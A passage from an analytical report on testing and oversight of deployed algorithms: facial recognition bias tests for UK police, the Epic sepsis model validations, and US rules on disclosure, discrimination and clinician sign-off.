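The DPIA failed because of the force's own decisions, which it could have corrected without information from NEC. The force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras, so its use of the system breached the right to private life. The DPIA assumed that there was no such breach, so it neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor covered measures to address them. The Information Commissioner's lawyer also complained that the DPIA ignored possible racial and gender bias, but the judges considered that point outside this ground of appeal.

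The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges stressed that a public body cannot delegate this duty and must try to get any relevant information it lacks. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not enable the force to meet its duty. The force had never sought to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

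The lower court had relied on the fact that an officer checks each alert. The Court of Appeal held that this check did not satisfy the equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, as judges have long warned juries. It also rejected the argument that a trial deserved more leniency, saying that gathering the information was, if anything, more important before or during a trial.

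The judges asked for reasonable steps and acknowledged that the duty "does not require the impossible". They granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and did not order it to obtain the training data or stop using the system. They said they hoped every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to make sure its software had no racial or gender bias.

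This left room for a better solution than the one Jain's evidence implied. An independent tester could measure the error rates directly. The balance of the training data would not have proved whether those rates were equal.

### Testing with 405 volunteers

A year after the judgment, London's Metropolitan Police won government funding for such a test. The Met and South Wales Police hired the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to run it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's method.

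The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, along with some teenage police cadets. The recruits reported their own age, sex and ethnicity. In July and August 2022 they walked repeatedly past the police cameras during four real deployments in London and one in Cardiff. They scanned a barcode after each pass, so the laboratory knew who had walked past and when, information Edgell had lacked.

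The volunteers were not on the police watchlists that day. Afterwards, the laboratory replayed the video through NeoFace with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Any match between a volunteer and one of these strangers was a false alert. The laboratory then added the volunteers' own photographs and ran the video again to measure how often the software recognised people on the watchlist.

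The table gives results for about 4,000 passes of each kind. The last three columns count the volunteers who triggered at least one false alert.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Passes with a false alert | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
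| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers and 3 of the 170 White volunteers. Mansfield found that Black people had significantly more false alerts at 0.58 and 0.56, and recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible. To follow this advice in live use, police only had to keep the threshold at or above the software's default.

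Mansfield called the system equitable at a threshold of 0.60 because the differences were not statistically significant. That conclusion is slightly too reassuring. All six people with false alerts at that threshold were Asian or Black, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If false alerts fell evenly across passes, the chance of all six being Asian or Black would be only about 3%. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the same pattern was unmistakable at lower thresholds, so it was probably present at 0.60 too.

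At 0.60, with slightly adjusted settings, the software recognised 83% of passes by Black women, compared with 88% to 91% for every other group of men and women. This difference was also just short of statistical significance.

The test had other limits. All five days were sunny, and the study did not test how officers judged the alerts or include people of mixed and other ethnicities. It covered only the version of NeoFace in use in 2022. NEC typically releases a new version every year, so the results cannot show whether the software used on Queen Street in 2017 was biased.

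### Why one force could not easily do this

A force without a large watchlist and volunteers could try counting false alerts in the street. But false alerts are rare, so finding none in a small sample would prove little.

By the statistical rule of three, if something does not happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 faces pass without a false alert, the force can conclude only that the false alert rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system with exactly that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alerts in 3,000 faces (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

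South Wales Police's own procedures allowed a false alert rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but the rate for a minority can be much higher than the overall rate. About 7% of people in the force's area belong to ethnic minorities. If they made up 7% of passers-by and all the false alerts fell on them, an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 70 for them.

Modern systems also produce far fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes. For a watchlist of 1,000 people, Mansfield estimated about one in 60,000 at the 0.60 threshold. To confirm this rate for ethnic minority passers-by, the force would need about 180,000 of them to pass without a false alert. That would mean scanning some 2.6 million passers-by in all and recording each person's ethnicity. The force scanned around 500,000 faces in its first 50 deployments.

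The laboratory avoided this by using a watchlist of 178,000 photographs. Each face on a watchlist is another chance of a false match, so the false alert rate rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Testing 4,000 passes against this watchlist therefore provides about as much evidence as testing 700,000 passes against a list of 1,000. The laboratory could then scale the measured rate down to the size of a real watchlist.

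Even so, no false alerts in 4,000 passes at the strictest threshold shows only, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,300 for the huge watchlist, or about 1 in 24,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 people. The uncertainty is greater than this, because the passes came from only about 400 people and the software falsely matches some faces repeatedly.

South Wales Police could perhaps have done all this alone, but it would have needed hundreds of volunteers and tens of thousands of photographs of people from each ethnic group. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused its dataset to test a live system from another supplier, Corsight, and the next police force to deploy such a system can read the results without recruiting anyone.

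### The national database

The laboratory also used the dataset to test the software that searches the Police National Database, which lets forces across the UK share intelligence. In these searches, called retrospective facial recognition, an investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check.

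Mansfield had already tested retrospective searches with NeoFace, which ranked the right person first every time. The police page *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes this result as showing no demographic variation in performance. But the result covers only searches for people whose photograph is in the database. If the person is not in it, any face the software returns is someone else's. In Mansfield's tests of such searches, 11 of the 17 volunteers with high scores against a stranger's photograph were Black.

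The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often a search using the database's Cognitec software found the right person, and how often a search for somebody not in the database returned a wrong match. The table shows the results. Cognitec's thresholds are not comparable with NeoFace's.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
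|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman returned a wrong match, compared with one in a thousand for a White woman. A wrong match could make a suspect of someone whose old custody photograph appears on the list. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have removed most of these errors and lowered the rate of correct matches by less than two percentage points, at least with the good photographs in the test.

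The choice of whose picture to search for could affect the make-up of the lists more than the algorithm's bias does. The laboratory found this by calculating how the lists would change if the searches followed the ethnic and gender balance of arrests.

### What the police did with the threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, but the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published these results only on 4 December 2025. Several days later, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, described internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. After police chiefs learned of the bias, the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it, but reversed the change the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, a unit based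 at the organisation that supported Bridges, but the article's quotations come from the council's own documents.

The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The police had reason to worry about this drop, since pictures from security cameras are often worse than the laboratory's and a correct match may get a low score. But some of the lost matches must have been wrong, and wrong matches waste police time and put innocent people at risk. The forces could have checked from their own case files alone how many of the extra matches at the lower threshold led to the right person, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

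The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that figure. If the figure comes from this test, the police were using a threshold at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database would return someone else.

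The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and relied on checks by operators and investigators. It said police had reissued training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match.

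### The inspection and the planned law

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. Some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

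So the human checks that the Home Office relied on while the biased software stayed in use were unreliable. The Court of Appeal had given a similar warning six years earlier. Few bad cases are known, which suggests that the checks usually work, but an officer who doesn't know that a match needs corroborating has little reason to look for a mistake.

Idemia's replacement for the Cognitec software has been slow to arrive. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same dataset, and in December 2025 the government expected it to enter service in 2026. But the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a November announcement, says that forces can start using it from 2027 and calls it "without bias". The Home Office was more accurate a year earlier, when it said the new software "can be used at settings" with no significant differences between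 groups. The police's choice of settings will matter as much as it did with the old software.

In South Wales, scrutiny of police facial recognition has shifted from the software to how officers use it. The force also uses NeoFace on smartphones to identify people whom officers have stopped. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 24% of people scanned in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. There were only 271 scans, and the arrest figures may not be the right comparison. But no laboratory test of the algorithm could have revealed this difference, because it comes from officers' decisions about whom to scan. The force had the figures in its own records and says it is reviewing its approach.

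The government also plans a law that would require independent bias tests for police technology and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would monitor compliance and enforce standards. A testing requirement would help forces that buy software nobody has examined, but it would not have changed the autumn 2024 decision, because police chiefs already had the laboratory's results. The equality duty might not have changed that decision either, because a public body that has properly considered the evidence may decide how much weight to give it. To prevent a repeat, the planned code of practice would have to specify who sets the threshold, require forces to publish it, and limit how far error rates may differ between groups.

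## A sepsis alert that hospitals bought and tested

A hospital that buys a risk score can count its false alarms and missed cases without seeing the model, because it knows every patient the software scored and its records later show which of them fell ill. South Wales Police, by contrast, could not work out how its software treated different groups, because it did not know who had walked past its cameras.

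The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 as part of its record software. The model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, the software alerts staff. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, together running hundreds of hospitals, were using the model.

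### The first independent test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the alert. They reviewed 38,455 adult stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%).

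The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC, called AUROC in Goyal and colleagues' audits, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

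An AUC does not show what staff would experience at a particular threshold. Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At that setting, 6,971 patients, or 18% of all stays, triggered an alert, and 1,709 patients with sepsis never triggered one.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
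| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Four standard measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who triggered an alert: 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who did not trigger one: 29,775 ÷ 35,903, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who did not develop sepsis: 29,775 ÷ 31,484, or 95%.

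The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because 93% of all patients did not develop sepsis, so predicting "no sepsis" for everybody would have been right nearly as often. The positive predictive value means that staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded the threshold, they would have to assess 109 to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

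The alert is useful only if it finds patients whom staff would otherwise treat too late. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Among the 1,709 it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. So the alert flagged roughly a fifth of the patients who were treated late, and staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each late-treated patient it flagged.

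### Epic's reply

Epic argued that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Its spokesperson said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also emphasised that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. For a disease this dangerous, flagging 183 such patients in under a year at one hospital is a real benefit, if the alerts came early enough for staff to act.

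The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC covers every possible threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the first version had fixed coefficients. A hospital could therefore change when the alert went off but not how the model ranked patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alert would have caught even fewer sepsis cases than the third it did catch.

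A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought this definition had little clinical value, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

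Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see its full formula and inputs. If so, these hospitals could see more of the model's workings than most deployers in other fields can, but that access did not protect them. A careful reader of the formula might have noticed that antibiotics were among the inputs and wondered whether the score rose only after doctors had begun treatment. But a hospital still had to run the model on its own patients to find out how much this mattered.

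### Scores that followed the doctors

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this suspicion on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the results three times, each time removing more of the scores that came late in a patient's illness.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
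|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Once Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than chance. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

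Some of the fall would have happened with any model, because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used vital signs, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So perhaps more than half of the decline in Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors were already doing. The cause makes no difference to a hospital, because an alert that comes after the doctor's order is too late to change it.

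The table also shows how easily a hospital could reach the wrong conclusion. An analyst who used each patient's highest score from the whole stay would report an AUC of 0.87 and recommend the product. The hospital has the data for a proper test, but someone has to know which scores to leave out.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its positive impact on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. But Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes from the model. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, however, and staff who are watching for sepsis tend to record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients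 survive.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis that gives stronger evidence that a sepsis alert can help. For one group, the record software flagged possible sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. The trial tested the flag and the notice together, so it cannot show how much the flag alone contributed. A hospital that tests only a score's accuracy will not learn whether using it speeds up treatment.

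### The revised model

Other hospitals' results with the first version varied widely. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In two county emergency departments in Texas, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

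Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, a more complex method than the first version's, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, they found the threshold in each one at which the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases.

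| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also held up much better when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores before doctors first ordered a sepsis test or antibiotics, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Epic seems to have fixed much of the problem outsiders had found, although the researchers could not say whether the model would do as well without retraining.

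The row of thresholds is the strongest argument for local testing. Police forces can reuse the National Physical Laboratory's results for the same software, but copying another hospital's threshold is risky. Michigan would have missed far more cases than it expected with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Hospitals with the old version don't need to run their own test to learn that they should consider switching, because the published comparisons are consistent, but someone on the staff has to read them.

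### What a hospital needs for its own test

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Epic supplied the model's structure and list of inputs, and the hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own encounters. The deployer now holds the training data, so it can answer impact assessment questions that it couldn't before. The model then ran silently from March to August 2024, scoring every patient without showing staff the results. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with what later happened.

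To do this, they first had to decide who had sepsis. They applied three accepted definitions to the same patients and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Even Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, may not match what doctors need. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met that definition. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before seeing the results, based on what it wants staff to do after an alert.

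A test also needs enough cases, especially to compare groups. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the version without local training silently in three Tufts Medicine hospitals for eleven weeks. The test covered 31,951 stays and 1,049 sepsis cases, but only 77 of those cases were Black patients. The alert caught 46 of the 77, or 60%, compared with 63% of White patients with sepsis. With so few cases, the true figure for Black patients could be anywhere from about 49% to 70%, so the test could not rule out a serious gap.

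Larger differences are detectable. The alert caught 67% of cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, but even the top of the plausible range for its rate, about 49%, is well below 67%.

Small hospitals have a harder time testing an alert because they see fewer sepsis cases. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham's test, which the government classes as critical access hospitals because they serve remote communities, together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. These included 102 sepsis cases under the broadest definition and 19 under the narrowest. A hospital of that size could estimate the alert's overall accuracy in about a year, but might need a decade to compare its accuracy across ethnic groups.

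The test also takes skilled staff. At Mass General Brigham, the team included emergency doctors, an infectious disease specialist and people from the digital department. They wrote database queries to apply each definition and checked the results against 35 patient records. The editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work, just as they support clinicians who adapt national treatment guidelines to local patients.

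Staff also have to decide whether to count false alerts by patient or by hour. At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour, which is closer to how staff receive alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the model's hourly AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later correct ones. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore test the model with silencing switched on.

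Finally, hospitals have to repeat the test. The Michigan hospital could not have used its data up to October 2019 to predict what happened the following spring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts that it paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. A software update can change results just as suddenly.

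Tests are also harder to interpret after launch. Once staff see the alerts, they may order more blood cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients, and most definitions of sepsis depend partly on those orders. The alert can then look accurate partly because staff responded to it. This is a good reason to test silently before launch, when nobody is reacting to the score. An individual doctor's experience covers too few cases to replace such a test.

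### How many hospitals do it

The most detailed national figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 79% had models from the supplier of their record software, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias.

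Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test them, as were hospitals with high profit margins and those belonging to a larger system. So the hospitals that know most about a model's internals also test the most, while many that buy a finished product rely on the supplier's figures. Small rural hospitals were less likely to use predictive models at all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This limits the harm from untested alerts there, but their patients also miss any benefit.

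In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% the year before, according to ASTP/ONC (2025), the federal office that oversees health information technology. Most of them evaluated models for accuracy and bias and checked them after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three quarters said that several entities shared responsibility for evaluation, which could mean that oversight was careful or that nobody in particular was in charge.

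Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and the surgical checklists showed that such reports can differ widely from practice. "Evaluated for accuracy" could describe either Mass General Brigham's silent test or a few hours of spreadsheet analysis by one analyst. The true share of hospitals with a sound test is probably lower than 61%.

### What suppliers have to disclose

Since 2025, federal rules have made it easier for hospitals to learn about the tools they buy. The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, certifies health record software. A rule it finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive AI tool they supply with it. These facts cover how the developer built, validated and maintains the tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The California Attorney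 General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

Source attributes alone would probably not have exposed the first sepsis model's weakness, because the developer supplies the performance figures and Epic believed its figures of 0.76 to 0.83. But a hospital could have used them to decide what to test. A buyer who reads that the developer identified sepsis from billing codes, or that antibiotics are among the inputs, has good reason to be suspicious.

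On 22 December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement as part of HTI-5, a proposed rule that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the disclosure of source attributes, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The office argues that the disclosures have not proved clinically useful and that withdrawing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The public could comment until 27 February 2026. In August, The Regulatory Review still described the withdrawal as a proposal, and the requirement applies until a final rule takes effect.

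The office may be right that few hospitals have used the information, but it said so when the requirement had applied for only about a year. Losing the requirement would matter little to Mass General Brigham, which can find out most of what it needs by testing, and Epic might well keep sharing documentation with its customers. It would matter more to a small hospital that can't run its own test and buys from a supplier that shares less.

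### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

The withdrawal would also weaken a separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, which implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. The rule prohibits hospitals, doctors and insurers covered by the law from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler tools such as flowcharts. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

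The health department added these two duties after commenters said it was hard for hospitals to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The department's civil rights office expected hospitals to find this out from the developers' source attributes (DLA Piper, 2024). If ASTP/ONC withdraws the disclosure requirement, hospitals will keep the duty but lose the right to the information meant to help them meet it. New York employers are in a similar position because they are responsible for audits of tools whose vendors have no obligations to them.

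The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which is a convenient but incomplete test. A model that does not use race can still work less well for Black patients, for example because it relies on laboratory tests that they receive less often. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but a hospital that checks only the list of inputs would miss the problem.

The revised sepsis model uses the patient's age, so hospitals that the rule covers have to consider age discrimination. They might find a gap like the one at Tufts, where a single threshold for all patients caught about a third of the cases among the youngest adults and two thirds among the oldest. This may be a reasonable trade-off, because sepsis is ten times as common in the older group and alerts about young patients were more often right. But a hospital can weigh that trade-off only if it has tested the alert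 by age group, and in the 2023 survey more than half of the hospitals using predictive models had not tested them for bias on their own patients.

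## Clinicians who must approve what an AI system suggests

Hospitals that have not tested an AI tool usually rely on the doctor or nurse who reads its output. Many laws also rely on clinicians, through sign-off rules that require a named professional to review and approve an AI suggestion before it takes effect. That professional rarely knows more than the hospital about how the provider built the tool, but can examine the patient. Lawmakers expect this to be enough to catch the tool's mistakes.

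### What the law expects of the review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the four conditions for exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The maker of software that meets all four conditions does not have to show FDA that it works.

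FDA recommends that makers disclose information that helps clinicians review the software's advice, including its inputs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, the results of clinical studies, and any data missing for the patient in question. In one of FDA's examples, the maker of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram states that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. But it does not adequately disclose the inputs, the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity in the data, or the variables behind each recommendation. FDA would regulate this software as a device because a doctor could not review the basis of its advice. A maker that discloses too little therefore loses its exemption. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, an unanswered question can lower a system's risk score.

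A sepsis alert like the one in the previous section counts as a device partly because staff have too little time to review it. FDA removed some of its language about time-critical decisions in 2026, according to the National Law Review, but it still considers urgency when it asks whether a doctor can review the advice independently. It also no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, such as one specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

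The exemption depends on whether the maker intends the software to enable a review by doctors. Nobody has to show that doctors carry out this review, or that they catch errors when they do, and better disclosure would not fix that. The maker is also the first to judge whether its product qualifies, much as New York employers decide whether the bias audit law covers their tools.

Some states regulate the professional's role. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must decide. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

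### Who is liable

Under American malpractice law, doctors must act as a reasonably careful colleague would. A doctor who approves a wrong suggestion cannot normally escape liability by blaming the software, and one who rejects a correct suggestion may have to explain why. The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. A patient can also sue the software's maker over a defective product, but the maker can argue that a trained professional decided whether to follow the suggestion. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so it is uncertain how they will divide liability.

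The EU has not settled the question either. The European Commission withdrew its proposed rules on AI liability in 2025, although the revised product liability directive of 2024 expressly covers software.

A doctor's sign-off can protect the maker of an AI system in two ways. The doctor's independent review helps keep the software outside device regulation, and it gives the maker a defence in court. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over.

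### Checking an answer and checking a tool

Doctors cannot tell how good a tool is by reviewing its suggestions one at a time, which weakens the case for placing responsibility on them. Suppose software suggests pneumonia for an 82-year-old with a cough. The doctor can listen to the patient's chest, look at the X-ray and order a blood test, and may well find that the suggestion is wrong. But these checks cannot show whether the software suggests pneumonia too often in patients over 80. Finding that out takes records from many patients with known outcomes, like the tens of thousands that hospitals used to test the sepsis alert.

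Even a doctor who recognised every error would learn little about an AI tool's accuracy from ordinary practice. Suppose the doctor reviews 40 suggestions a month. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would make two errors in an average month. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time would make two or fewer in about one month in five, so the doctor could easily mistake the worse tool for the better one. Real doctors also miss some errors, so they will tend to overestimate a tool's accuracy.

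In its guidance, FDA asks each professional to judge the tool as well as its answer. It recommends giving readers enough detail to assess whether the data represent their own patients and how well the algorithm might perform on them. Mass General Brigham needed a whole team to answer that question about one sepsis model, so a busy doctor will not answer it from a product label.

Managers may also overestimate how many wrong answers a reviewer stops. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 60% of the wrong ones lets 30 errors through, so review cuts the error rate only from 5% to 3%. If the same reviewer also replaces 2% of the 950 correct outputs with something wrong, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 49, almost as many as with no review. In both cases the hospital has 1,000 signed outputs on file, and it would still have 1,000 if an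 update doubled the tool's error rate and 60 of its errors got through instead of 30.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers have planted wrong suggestions to measure how many of them clinicians accept. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out.

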